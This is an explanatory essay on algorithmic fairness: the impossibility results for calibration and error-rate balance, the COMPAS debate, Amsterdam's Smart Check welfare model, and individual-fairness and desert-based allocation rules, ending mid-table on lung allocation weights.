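An innocent member of group A is four times as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of group B, even though flags are equally reliable in both groups and the model finds the same share of the people it is meant to find in each. Group A has more people to find, so it has more correct flags. Because the same proportion of flags is wrong in both groups, group A also has more wrong flags, and these are spread over fewer innocent people.

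A designer could keep the precision at 80% and give both groups a false positive rate of 5% only by letting the true positive rates differ. The model would then wrongly flag only 25 people in group A and, at 80% precision, correctly flag only 100, missing 400 of the 500 who have the property. Predictive parity is therefore compatible with equal false positive rates or equal false negative rates, but in general not with both.

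A model that never flags anyone wrongly is an exception. Its precision is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group, so it can satisfy both predictive parity and error-rate balance even if it misses, say, 40% of the people with the property in each group. Few real models come close to having no false positives.

In Broward County, the false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.9 times the rate for White defendants. If precision and true positive rates had been equal, the difference in base rates alone would have produced a ratio of about 1.6. The actual ratio was higher because the true positive rates also differed, with COMPAS flagging 72% of Black reoffenders and 52% of White ones. Slightly higher precision for Black defendants offset part of that effect. The equation shows that Northpointe could not have equalised both error rates while keeping predictive parity, but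 it does not show that the gap in false positive rates had to be this large.

### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's result concerns flags. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related one about the scores themselves, with three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among members of each group who score 0.3, 30% have the property, and likewise for every other score. This is stricter than the definition in the table above, which requires only that the share be the same in each group.
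- Balance for the positive class: people who have the property receive the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the negative class: people who lack the property receive the same average score in each group.

The two balance conditions extend error-rate balance to scores. The theorem is that all three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly.

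There is a short way to see why. Let x be the average score of people with the property and y the average score of people without it, and suppose that both are the same in each group. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, because the people at each score contain exactly the share of positives that the score indicates. So for each group

p = px + (1 − p)y

which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be the same too. The rearrangement fails only when x is 1, which forces y to be 0. In that case everyone with the property scores 1 and everyone without it scores 0, which is perfect prediction.

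The argument holds however the scores are produced, even if they are a judge's private estimates, so a court could not avoid the conflict by dropping COMPAS and asking judges to estimate the same risks.

### Tolerances and trade-off curves

These results concern exact equality. A designer can instead require the gap between groups to stay below a tolerance, as with γ in the constrained problem described earlier, and several definitions may then hold at once. In the worked example, the false positive rates were 20% and 5%. If group B's base rate were 45% instead of 20%, its false positive rate would be 16.4%, which is within 4 points of group A's. The gap would also be under 4 points if the base rates stayed at 50% and 20% but precision and the true positive rate both rose to 95%, because the false positive rates would then be 5% and 1.25%. Either model would satisfy predictive parity exactly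 and stay within a tolerance of 5 points on false positive rates.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that scores can meet all three of their fairness conditions only if base rates are equal across groups or prediction is perfect. If scores nearly meet all three, base rates must be nearly equal or prediction nearly perfect.

Two rates can have a small gap but still a large ratio. With rates of 5% and 1.25%, innocent members of group A remain four times as likely to be flagged. The tolerance can limit either the difference or the ratio, so that choice is another parameter, and it matters most when mistakes are rare.

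When the base rates are far apart and the model is mediocre, keeping one gap within a tolerance widens the other. Suppose the designer leaves group A alone but, for a random selection of people in group B, ignores the model and flags 80% of them by lottery. Group B's true positive rate stays at 80%, but more of its members are wrongly flagged.

| False positive rate in B | Gap in false positive rates | Precision in B | Gap in precision | Mistakes (of 2,000) |
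|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 points | 80% | 0 | 280 |
| 10% | 10 points | 67% | 13 points | 320 |
| 15% | 5 points | 57% | 23 points | 360 |
| 20% | 0 | 50% | 30 points | 400 |

Plotting one gap against the other gives a trade-off curve. This curve is crude because a designer could also change the thresholds or improve the model. A better one, the Pareto curve, would include only models for which no gap can shrink without widening another gap or adding mistakes. A designer could use it to avoid needless unfairness on both measures, but would still have to choose among the models on it.

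The table also shows why equality is not always an improvement. In the last row, the model wrongly flags 120 more people in group B than in the first row, and nobody in group A is better off. Many people who object to a high false positive rate in one group want that rate to fall, and would not accept raising the other group's rate instead. A ceiling on each group's error rate fits that aim better than a limit on the gap between groups.

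Some pairs of fairness definitions can both hold exactly. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022), a blog post, points out that calibration and equal error rates are compatible. This does not contradict the theorem, because calibration is a condition on scores, while error rates depend on the decisions made from them.

| | Flagged (score above 0.4) | Not flagged |
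|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 people score 0.8, and 400 have the property | 500 people score 0.2, and 100 have the property |
| Group B | 320 people score 0.5, and 160 have the property | 680 people score about 0.06, and 40 have the property |

The scores are calibrated in both groups, and everyone faces the same threshold. Each group has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. Predictive parity fails, because a flag is correct 80% of the time in group A and 50% of the time in group B. The theorem's balance conditions also fail, because innocent people score 0.32 on average in group A and about 0.15 in group B. A designer who wants only calibrated scores and equal error rates can have both here, but the flags in group B are no better than those in the last row of the previous table.

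Another approach lets the model pass some cases to a human. If it passes on enough of them, the remaining members of the two groups may have equal base rates, and all the conditions can then hold among them. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* notes that the conflict still applies to the whole process, including the human's decisions.

### Which definition should give way

The theorems show that when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, no model can fully meet all the conditions, so at least one has to be dropped or loosened. It would follow that every such model is unfair only if fairness required all the conditions, and most of the philosophical replies deny that it does.

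Hedden replies with an invented case in which nothing could be unfair. Everyone receives a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, then enters one of two rooms at random. The algorithm uses the number on the label as its score and predicts heads if the score exceeds 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to predict better.

In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at exactly the labelled rates, each room has 10 heads among its 20 people, so the base rates are equal. Yet an algorithm that predicts heads for labels above 0.5 has a false positive rate of 30% in room A and 40% in room B, false negative rates of 10% and 40%, and precision of 75% and 60%. The algorithm violates all of Hedden's eleven criteria except calibration.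 Hedden concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness, since a perfectly fair algorithm can fail them all.

The rooms' error rates differ because room A contains clearer cases. A coin labelled 0.125 is easier to predict than one labelled 0.4. Real groups can also differ in how clear their cases are, so their error rates can be unequal even when their base rates are equal and the same standard applies to both.

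The example is convincing as far as it goes, but Hedden limits the claim to predictions, not the decisions people base on them, and admits that rooms are unlike races. Nobody has been oppressed for being in room B, and being there does not affect anyone's coin. In a reply for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, critics accept that the ten criteria are not necessary for every system, but say that Hedden's argument does not apply to most automated decision systems in use today and that the criteria might be necessary for some of them.

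Hedden's case for calibration is less developed. The coin example does not rule out calibration as a requirement of fairness, and without calibration the same score would be evidence of different things in different groups. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, objects that people do not ordinarily regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in areas such as hiring, and doubts that algorithms should be judged differently.

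Even if fairness requires calibration, calibration guarantees little. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, imagine a bank that wants to refuse loans to Black applicants. Black and White applicants within each postal district default at similar rates, but Black applicants tend to live in districts with more defaults. If the bank scores people only by district, ignoring income and credit history, its scores are calibrated by race, and it can use them to turn away nearly all Black applicants, including many who would have repaid.

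Calibration also depends on which groups the designer checks. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race in Broward County but not by sex. Fewer than half of the women who scored 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men with the same score.

Calibration is also the condition that designers are most likely to meet without trying. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt show in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* that in many settings ordinary training, with no fairness constraint, produces scores that are approximately calibrated for each group. They also prove that the closer such scores come to the best possible, the more they violate the conditions based on error rates and on statistical parity. So a designer who insists only on calibration may end up with much the same model as one who never considered fairness. Satisfying calibration is therefore weak evidence that a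 designer took special care over fairness, though this is no objection to calibration itself.

### Error rates and the spread of risk

Corbett-Davies and Goel are more critical of error rates. They argue that fairness depends on whether the riskiest person the court releases, the one at the threshold, is equally risky in each group. A false positive rate also depends on how risk is spread among people far above and below the threshold, so it can change even when the threshold stays the same.

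In their hypothetical example, prosecutors start enforcing the law on minor drug offences that disproportionately involve Black people. The newly arrested people pose little risk of violence, so the court releases them before trial. Suppose the court had been detaining 200 of the 1,000 Black defendants who would not have reoffended, and the new policy adds another 1,000 who would not have reoffended, all released. The false positive rate falls from 20% to 10%. By this measure the court has become fairer to Black defendants, although it treats the original 1,000 as before and the policy has arguably harmed the community.

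Less accurate predictions can also lower a group's false positive rate. Using the Broward County data, Corbett-Davies and Goel made the risk estimates for Black defendants less accurate by giving low-risk and high-risk people the same averaged score. The false positive rates became equal only when the estimates for Black defendants were barely better than chance. A designer could therefore meet a limit on error rates by discarding information, although some computer scientists favour such limits because they would push designers to collect better data about the group with more errors.

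Corbett-Davies and Goel instead recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying one threshold to everybody. If society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, the threshold is 25%. They calculate that the least harmful way to equalise false positive rates in Broward County would replace this threshold with two, 17% and 31%. (Their text assigns 17% to Black defendants, but the rest of their argument requires it to apply to White defendants.) The court would then detain White defendants with a 20% risk and release Black defendants with a 28% risk. White defendants would face too strict a standard, and Black communities would suffer much of the extra crime, because most victims of violence know their attacker.

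Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, reaches a similar conclusion, and argues that when scores are calibrated and base rates differ, equal false positive rates always require different thresholds. This is usually true, but the example with a single threshold of 0.4 is an exception.

The case for one threshold depends on two assumptions that its supporters acknowledge. The first is that the risk estimates are accurate, but biased arrest records would distort both the estimates and the measured base rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend predicting arrests for violent crime, which seem less affected by this bias. The second is that detention does the same harm to everyone. If detaining a Black defendant does more harm on average, the same weighing of harms and benefits could justify a higher threshold for Black defendants.

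### Error rates as evidence

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends the use of error rates in assessing fairness. She argues that predictive parity helps a judge decide what to believe about a defendant, while fairness usually concerns what the judge does. The same belief can justify different actions. A juror who is 75% sure that a defendant punched someone should acquit him in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one, because the law treats a wrongful conviction as a much worse mistake than a wrongful award of damages.

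Hellman therefore looks at the balance between the two kinds of error. COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 Black defendants as likely to reoffend and missed 532 who did, while it wrongly flagged 349 White defendants and missed 461. Most of its errors about Black defendants overestimated their risk, and most of its errors about White defendants underestimated it. Hellman regards such a difference as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the tool is adding to an earlier injustice, but not as unfair in itself. Hellman thinks the best remedy is greater accuracy, which may require the model to take race into account, because a factor such as unstable housing might predict reoffending for White defendants but not for Black ones.

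This proposal is ambiguous because Hellman refers both to the ratio of false positives to false negatives and to the ratio of their rates. In the worked example with 80% precision, the model makes 100 errors of each kind in group A and 40 of each kind in group B, so the ratio of errors is 1 in both groups. The ratio of rates is 1 in group A (20% to 20%) but 0.25 in group B (5% to 20%). If two groups have different base rates and the same imperfect precision, equalizing the ratio of errors requires equal true positive rates, while equalizing the ratio of rates requires different ones. In COMPAS, neither ratio is equal across groups.

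Belief and action are also not fully separate. A court that applies one threshold to uncalibrated scores in effect holds two groups to different standards, so calibration affects action too. But error rates measure who is harmed by the model's mistakes, which calibration does not. Chouldechova calculates this harm for a simple sentencing policy in which a flag adds a fixed amount to the penalty. If a flag adds ten months, the false positive rates in Broward County imply that Black defendants who would not reoffend serve about two months longer, on average, than White defendants who would not.

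Hedden and Hellman disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both hold that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness without constituting it. The strength of that evidence depends on how much of the gap the base rates and the spread of risk would produce anyway, which researchers can estimate. Whether the remaining burden on innocent people justifies a different threshold is a question about values.

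The answer may also depend on what a flag is used for. Long imagines a programme that gives money to the defendants most likely to be rearrested. Equalising false positive rates would then mean requiring Black defendants to have higher risk scores to receive the money, which few of COMPAS's critics would want. The scores and error rates are the same as before, but a false positive now benefits the defendant. The formula doesn't include this difference, so whoever chooses a definition has to know what will happen to the people the model flags.

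## Amsterdam's welfare model, a test of one chosen fairness definition

In 2019 Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check, a model to predict which applications for benefits needed investigation. Caseworkers already made this judgement by reading each application. The city hoped that using the model would let it investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those investigations, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

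Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the aim was to keep people from going into debt by having to repay excess benefits, not to catch as many fraudsters as possible. Investigations can also do harm, because investigators can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced, and payments may arrive late. According to figures from a city adviser in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of investigations of applications find no wrongdoing.

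The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. If an application scored above 0.56, one enforcement employee checked whether it deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and someone in another department decided on the benefit.

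The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in the ordinary process.

### Why the city chose the false positive share

The city decided that each group should have the same false positive share, so that wrongful investigations would fall evenly across groups. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city rejected the false discovery rate because that measure is mainly about the model's efficiency, not the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

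The choice matches one branch of a decision tree in *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022). For interventions that can hurt people, the tree includes the three measures of wrong flags described earlier, and recommends the false positive share when the concern is for everyone in a group. The handbook also considers the share more practical because it requires only the number of wrong flags and the size of the group. To calculate a false positive rate, the city would also need to know how many of the unflagged applications were in order.

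For an earlier model that helped staff prioritise reports of illegal holiday rentals, data scientists at the City of Amsterdam were also concerned about needless investigations and consulted the same tree, but they chose a different formula, the false positive rate. The concern therefore does not by itself determine which formula to use.

### What the first model's figures imply

Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first version of Smart Check. The base rates in the last row follow from the other figures.

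| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Implied base rate | about 60% | about 47% |

By three of the four measures, the model was harder on non-Dutch applicants. By the false discovery rate it was harder on Dutch applicants.

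The measures are closely connected. The false positive share is the flag rate multiplied by the false discovery rate:

wrong flags/everyone = (flags/everyone) × (wrong flags/flags)

For non-Dutch applicants this is 0.5304 × 0.3333, or 17.68%. If two groups have the same false positive share and the same false discovery rate, and the model wrongly flags at least some applicants, the groups must also have the same flag rate. Equalising both measures would therefore have required flagging Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at the same rate.

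Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the proportion of people in each group whose applications did not need investigation. For non-Dutch applicants that is 17.68/43.88, or about 40%, so the base rate of applications labelled investigation-worthy is about 60%. For Dutch applicants it is 13.70/25.86, or about 53%, so the base rate is about 47%.

Suppose the city had equalised both measures by flagging 40% of each group's applications, with 35% of the flags wrong. In each group, 14% of applications would be wrongly flagged and 26% correctly flagged. But the model would find only 43% of the non-Dutch applications that needed investigation (26/60), compared with 55% of the Dutch ones (26/47). The false positive rate would also be higher for non-Dutch applications (14/40, or 35%) than for Dutch ones (14/53, or 26%), so someone who thinks fairness depends on how innocent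 people are treated could reject the city's definition.

### Reweighting the training data

Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which is unusual, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

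To correct the model's bias by nationality, the city reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. An invented example with 100 cases in each group shows how this works.

| | Investigation-worthy | Not investigation-worthy |
|---|---|---|
| Western nationality | 47 cases, each with weight 1.14 | 53 cases, each with weight 0.88 |
| Non-Western nationality | 60 cases, each with weight 0.89 | 40 cases, each with weight 1.16 |

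After weighting, each group counts as about 53.5 investigation-worthy cases and 46.5 others, so features associated with nationality are less useful to the model for predicting which cases are worth investigating. The city adjusted its weights in the same directions. Unlike a limit γ on the gap between groups, reweighting does not directly control the false positive share, so the designers had to test whether the groups' shares had moved closer together.

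After the reweighting, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share. But the city had corrected only for nationality, and men were still more likely to be wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants had widened. The city later said that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the reweighted model could still discriminate against combinations of groups, such as women with a migration background.

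### Whether reducing one disparity must increase another

The reweighting also widened the gap in false discovery rates. This is unsurprising, because flags on Dutch applicants were already wrong more often. If a model starts flagging less clear cases among Dutch applicants and stops flagging them among non-Dutch applicants, the gap will grow.

Lighthouse Reports goes further and overstates the mathematics, comparing the problem to a game of whack-a-mole in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. The impossibility results show only that the measures cannot all be equal. Several gaps can still shrink together, as two hypothetical changes to Amsterdam's first model show.

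| Gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, in percentage points | First model | A random fifth of non-Dutch flags cancelled | Wrong flags and missed cases halved in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 18.5 | 7.9 | 15.6 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 6.3 | 1.1 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 9.2 | 9.0 |

Cancelling flags at random narrows three of the gaps and leaves the fourth unchanged. It is not a good policy because it treats people differently by nationality and misses more applications that need attention. Halving the errors narrows all four gaps and would be an improvement under any definition of fairness, but the city would have needed a much better model. The trade-off Amsterdam faced resulted from the particular correction it made to a fairly inaccurate model.

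### The pilot

In 2023 the city piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 incoming applications. Women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, so both biases in the first model had reversed. Lighthouse Reports also found that the pilot mostly increased the number of investigations, which were about as likely to find something as under the old process.

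The city's own account is more favourable. Its research site, openresearch.amsterdam, says the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because more investigations with the same success rate would mean more false positives. Neither is based on a side-by-side comparison, since the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, according to Lighthouse Reports. The Lighthouse figures also come from tests the city ran on its behalf, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

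In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project. The pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. The team had wanted about another year to improve it.

For the holiday-rental model, the data scientists had accepted any ratio from 0.8 to 1.25 between two groups' false positive rates. If the city had applied the same tolerance to the false positive share in Smart Check, the first model would have failed on nationality, because the ratio between non-Dutch and Dutch applicants was 1.29. The pilot would have passed on gender, with a ratio of 1.22 between women and men.

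### Values, labels and a different population

The city's choice of fairness definition explains some of the objections to Smart Check. Someone who cared most about the false discovery rate, or about parents, could have called the reweighted model unfair even after it passed the city's test. But that choice cannot explain the pilot's result, because there the model failed by the city's own measure.

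The city also admitted that its labelling was open to interpretation. A false positive was a flagged application that a reviewer thought did not need investigation, so a stricter reviewer would have produced different error rates from the same flags. In the handbook's tree, the question "Do you trust the labels?" comes before any of the measures based on errors, so choosing the false positive share assumes that the answer is yes.

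Someone had also picked each past case for investigation, so the cases were not a random sample. If caseworkers investigated Dutch applicants on weaker grounds, as that group's higher rate of wrongful flags might suggest, fewer of those investigations would have found a problem. The base rates of 47% and 60% could then differ even if both groups made mistakes equally often. In that case the reweighting would have corrected for a difference that did not exist among applicants overall.

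The third cause was the change of population. Suppose that half the training cases were investigation-worthy but only 7% of new applications were, and that both kinds of application looked the same as they had in training. In the training data, a score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. Multiplying by 7/93 to account for the lower base rate gives odds of about 0.096, or a probability of roughly 9%. The model would therefore flag people with a 9% chance of needing investigation, not the 56% their score implied.

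This changes the value judgement that the threshold implies. By the formula F/(F + M) given earlier, a threshold of 0.56 implies that a wrong flag is slightly worse than a missed case. A threshold of 9% implies that a missed case is about ten times as bad as a wrong flag, nearly the opposite of what the city said it wanted. The calculation is rough, because the 7% is only the share that caseworkers flagged. But it fits Lighthouse Reports' conclusion that the threshold was too low and that raising it would have solved the excessive flagging.

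A higher threshold would not necessarily have removed the new biases, and their cause is less clear. The reweighted model was more likely to wrongly flag men than women in testing, but the reverse was true in the pilot. The model had not changed, so the reversal must have come from different applicants, different judgements about which flags were wrong, or chance.

With so few applications, the gap may well be due to chance. In a hypothetical pilot with 800 men and 800 women, the model might wrongly flag 80 men and 98 women, about 22% more. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 15% of the time. The real numbers may have been more decisive, but the example shows how the city could find a 22% gap and still call its analysis inconclusive.

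### The objections of welfare recipients' representatives

The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, had opposed Smart Check long before the pilot. In March 2022, after several meetings with the developers, it advised the city to stop the project. It argued that treating age as a sign of risk was discriminatory, that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control, and that processing so much personal data was "disproportionate" when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

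The developers removed age and some other variables, which answered part of the first objection. The other two objections did not depend on how the model distributed its errors. Even with identical false positive shares in every group, the model would have processed every applicant's data to find a small number of problems. De Koning thought the council would never have supported the project because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. Even if so, that doesn't answer the proportionality argument, which de Zwart also made when he advised the city to stop. He suggested that the city could instead build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.

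The city reasonably answered concerns about bias by comparing the model with what it would replace. Before the pilot's results were known, its entry in the Dutch register of algorithms, *Researchworthiness* (City of Amsterdam), stated that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, later pointed out that stopping the model meant returning to caseworkers whose decisions were also biased. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated, as she said the council had always maintained, but she did not consider this an argument for the model.

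In a 2024 letter to the city council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen* (City of Amsterdam), Groot Wassink wrote that the city could not prevent bias entirely because every person has it. He announced a trial of random checks alongside those prompted by specific signals, to see whether bias affects enforcement. Random checks would also show how often each group's cases contain problems, which the records used to train Smart Check could not show.

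## Deservedness as a similarity measure, a target and a set of weights

The formulas that Amsterdam considered compare a model's mistakes about different groups. They can't be used to choose between two people when only one can have what both want. The city didn't have to make that choice, because it could pay benefits to everyone who qualified. A transplant service has fewer organs than patients, and a popular university has fewer places than applicants, so both need a rule for ranking people by the strength of their claims.

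### Grounds for a claim

The political theorist Jon Elster used the term "local justice" for the way individual institutions, such as hospitals and universities, share out scarce goods and burdens. *From fair predictions to just decisions* (2022) applies this idea to algorithms and describes four principles an institution might follow: equality, desert, need and efficiency. Waiting time is another common principle. These principles often favour different people, even when everyone agrees on the medical facts.

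| Ground | Who should receive the only available lung |
|---|---|
| Merit | The patient who has done most to earn it, for example by once donating a kidney |
| Need | The patient who will die soonest without it |
| Benefit | The patient who will gain the most years of life from it |
| Waiting | The patient who has been on the list longest |
| Equal entitlement | The winner of a lottery in which everyone has the same chance |

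Philosophers often use "desert" for something close to the first ground alone. Joel Feinberg argued in a 1963 essay that people deserve things because of what they are like or what they have done, and that deserving something differs from being entitled to it under a rule. The best runner in a race may deserve to win, but if she falls and loses, she is not entitled to the prize. An allocation algorithm creates entitlements. If the rules give the lung to the patient with the highest score, that patient is entitled to it, but people can still ask whether another patient had a stronger claim.

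*From fair predictions to just decisions* separates the prediction an institution makes about each candidate from the principle it then uses to decide. A bank might justly decide to lend to the applicants most likely to repay, and still treat women unfairly because its model underestimates their chances. The two steps are not fully separate, because the principle determines what the model has to predict. A hospital that prioritises patients by need has to predict how long they will live without treatment, while one that prioritises them by benefit also has to predict how long they will live with it.

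### When claims are equal

If everyone's claim is equally strong, no ranking is necessary. Researchers in fair division, the mathematical study of how to share things out, often look for an *envy-free* division, in which nobody would rather have someone else's share. *Designing Algorithms and the Fairness Criteria They Should Satisfy* discusses flatmates dividing the rooms and the rent.

Suppose Ann and Ben rent a flat for $1,000. Ann thinks the large room is worth $700 and the small one $300, while Ben values them at $600 and $400. If Ann takes the large room for $650 and Ben pays $350 for the small one, each pays $50 less than they think their room is worth. If they swapped rooms and rents, each would pay $50 more than they think their new room is worth, so each would be $100 worse off. At any price for the large room between $600 and $700, both still pay less than they think their room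 is worth and would lose by swapping, though the amounts differ.

This test assumes that Ann and Ben have equal claims to the rooms. If Ben needs the large room because he uses a wheelchair but cannot afford to offer more for it, the division might be envy-free in this technical sense and still be wrong.

A lung is harder to share, because nobody can divide it and the law forbids patients to pay each other for it. The patients who don't get it will envy the one who does. A lottery would remove the envy before the draw by giving everyone the same chance, but it too treats all claims as equal. Weighted versions of envy-freeness allow for unequal claims, but someone has to supply the weights.

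### A similarity measure

The best-known definition of fairness between individuals comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They turn the rule that similar people should receive similar treatment, which *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) links to Aristotle's idea of justice as consistency, into a condition on every pair of people, x and y:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

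M is the decision rule, which gives each person a probability of each outcome. D is the distance between the two people's probabilities. For a yes-or-no decision, it can be the difference between their chances of a yes. The similarity measure d is the distance between the people themselves, from 0 if they are alike in every relevant way to 1 if they are entirely different. If two applicants are 0.1 apart under d and one has a 70% chance of admission, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%.

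The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out in 1961 that the maxim "treat like cases alike" is empty until someone decides which similarities matter. In this formula, d encodes that decision. Suppose one applicant scores 1400 on an entrance test after attending a wealthy school, and another scores 1300 after attending a poor one. A university could compare them in several ways.

| Similarity measure | Distance between the applicants | If the first has a 90% chance, the second must have |
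|---|---|---|
| Difference in scores, divided by 500 | 0.2 | At least 70% |
| The same, after adding 100 points for attending a poor school | 0 | Exactly 90% |
| Difference in scores, divided by 100 | 1 | Any chance at all |

The algorithm is the same in each case. Dwork and colleagues prove that, for any measure the university supplies, it finds the decision rule that best serves the university's goals among those that satisfy the condition. They call their method "agnostic" about whether the measure is correct.

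They also explain that adjustments like the one in the second row are made because scores may miss potential that people had no chance to develop. John Rawls argued more radically in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that nobody deserves the talents or family circumstances they were born with. People who believe that applicants have earned their scores will prefer the first measure to the second, though they can agree with those who prefer the second about what each applicant scored.

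Dwork and colleagues expect that a regulator or civil rights organisation would often supply the measure, and that it would be public and open to revision. In practice, they say, it would probably be "society's current best approximation to the truth". Even people who agree on the general principle may find the details hard to settle. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives the example of a company with two jobs and three eligible applicants, where someone must decide whether the first applicant is closer to the second or the third, and by how much. With 1,000 applicants, there are 499,500 pairs to compare. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) proposes asking experts to judge only a small sample of pairs, but this cannot guarantee that the condition holds for every pair.

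The condition usually rules out a sharp cutoff, because a university that admits everyone with 1300 and rejects everyone with 1290 treats nearly identical people in opposite ways. Under the first measure in the table, the chance of admission could rise by at most 20 percentage points for every 100 points of score, so a lottery would decide admission for many applicants.

The condition also doesn't establish who has the stronger claim. It limits how much a difference between people may matter, but the distance from x to y is the same as the distance from y to x, so a university could give the applicant with 1300 a 90% chance and the one with 1400 a 70% chance. A rule that gave everyone the same chance would also satisfy the condition.

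### A target

Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, do say whom to favour. They imagine a lender that repeatedly chooses among applicants from several groups and finds out only whether the people it chose repay. An applicant's quality is the reward the lender can expect from the loan. The algorithm may learn a separate formula for each group, so a test score can count for less among people who could afford tutors. With high probability, the algorithm must satisfy the following condition in every round and for every pair of applicants i and j:

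πᵢ > πⱼ only if fᵢ > fⱼ

Here πᵢ is applicant i's chance of getting the loan and fᵢ is that applicant's true quality. The algorithm must never favour a worse applicant over a better one, even while it is still learning who is better.

To manage this, it favours one applicant over another only when the evidence is clear. Suppose the lender estimates the expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.75 to 0.90 for applicant A, 0.65 to 0.78 for B, 0.55 to 0.67 for C and 0.30 to 0.45 for D. A and B must have the same chance, because their ranges overlap and either could be better. The same is true of B and C, so all three must have the same chance, even though A is clearly better than C. Only D can safely have a lower chance.

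This condition would not change the choices of a lender who already knew everyone's quality, because that lender would choose the best applicants anyway. But Joseph and colleagues prove that it slows learning. Without the condition, an algorithm can start to close the gap with the best possible policy after a number of rounds roughly proportional to the number of groups, k, whereas any algorithm that satisfies the condition needs a number of rounds that grows in proportion to k³. Ordinary algorithms learn faster because they sometimes favour worse applicants to find out more about them. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016) points out that this happens in a shrinking share of rounds, but can still affect a large number of people.

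Joseph and colleagues avoid designing a similarity measure by using expected reward, which they describe as a natural one. But someone still has to decide what counts as a reward. Suppose applicant A has a 98% chance of repaying a $100 loan with $5 interest, applicant B has a 90% chance of repaying one with $20 interest, and the lender loses the full $100 if either defaults. A is more likely to repay, but lending to B has a higher expected profit, $8 against $2.90. The algorithm is therefore not allowed to favour B over A if the reward is repayment, or A over B if the reward is profit.

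The guarantee also assumes that the recorded rewards are accurate. If the reward is a manager's rating, and managers rate women lower than men for the same work, the algorithm could rank a man above a woman who does slightly better work, and the proof would still hold for the ratings. Treating ratings as merit is the same kind of mistake as treating health costs as health needs, but it is harder to correct when people disagree about what merit is.

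### A set of weights

Many institutions recognise several grounds at once. They score each candidate on each ground and add up the scores using weights. Suppose patient A scores 90 for urgency and 40 for expected benefit, while patient B scores 50 and 75. If w is the weight on urgency and 1 − w the weight on benefit, their totals are:

A: 90w + 40(1 − w) = 40 + 50w

B: 50w + 75(1 − w) = 75 − 25w

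The totals are equal when 75w = 35, so A comes first if urgency has more than 46.7% of the weight, and B comes first if it has less.

Real preferences fall on both sides of that line. In 2020, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which oversees organ allocation in the United States, surveyed 196 people, mostly hospital professionals or patients, while designing a new score for lung patients. Participants weighed urgency against survival after a transplant, the two components of the previous lung score. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020) reported the results by group.

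| Source of the weights | Urgency | Patient A | Patient B | First in line |
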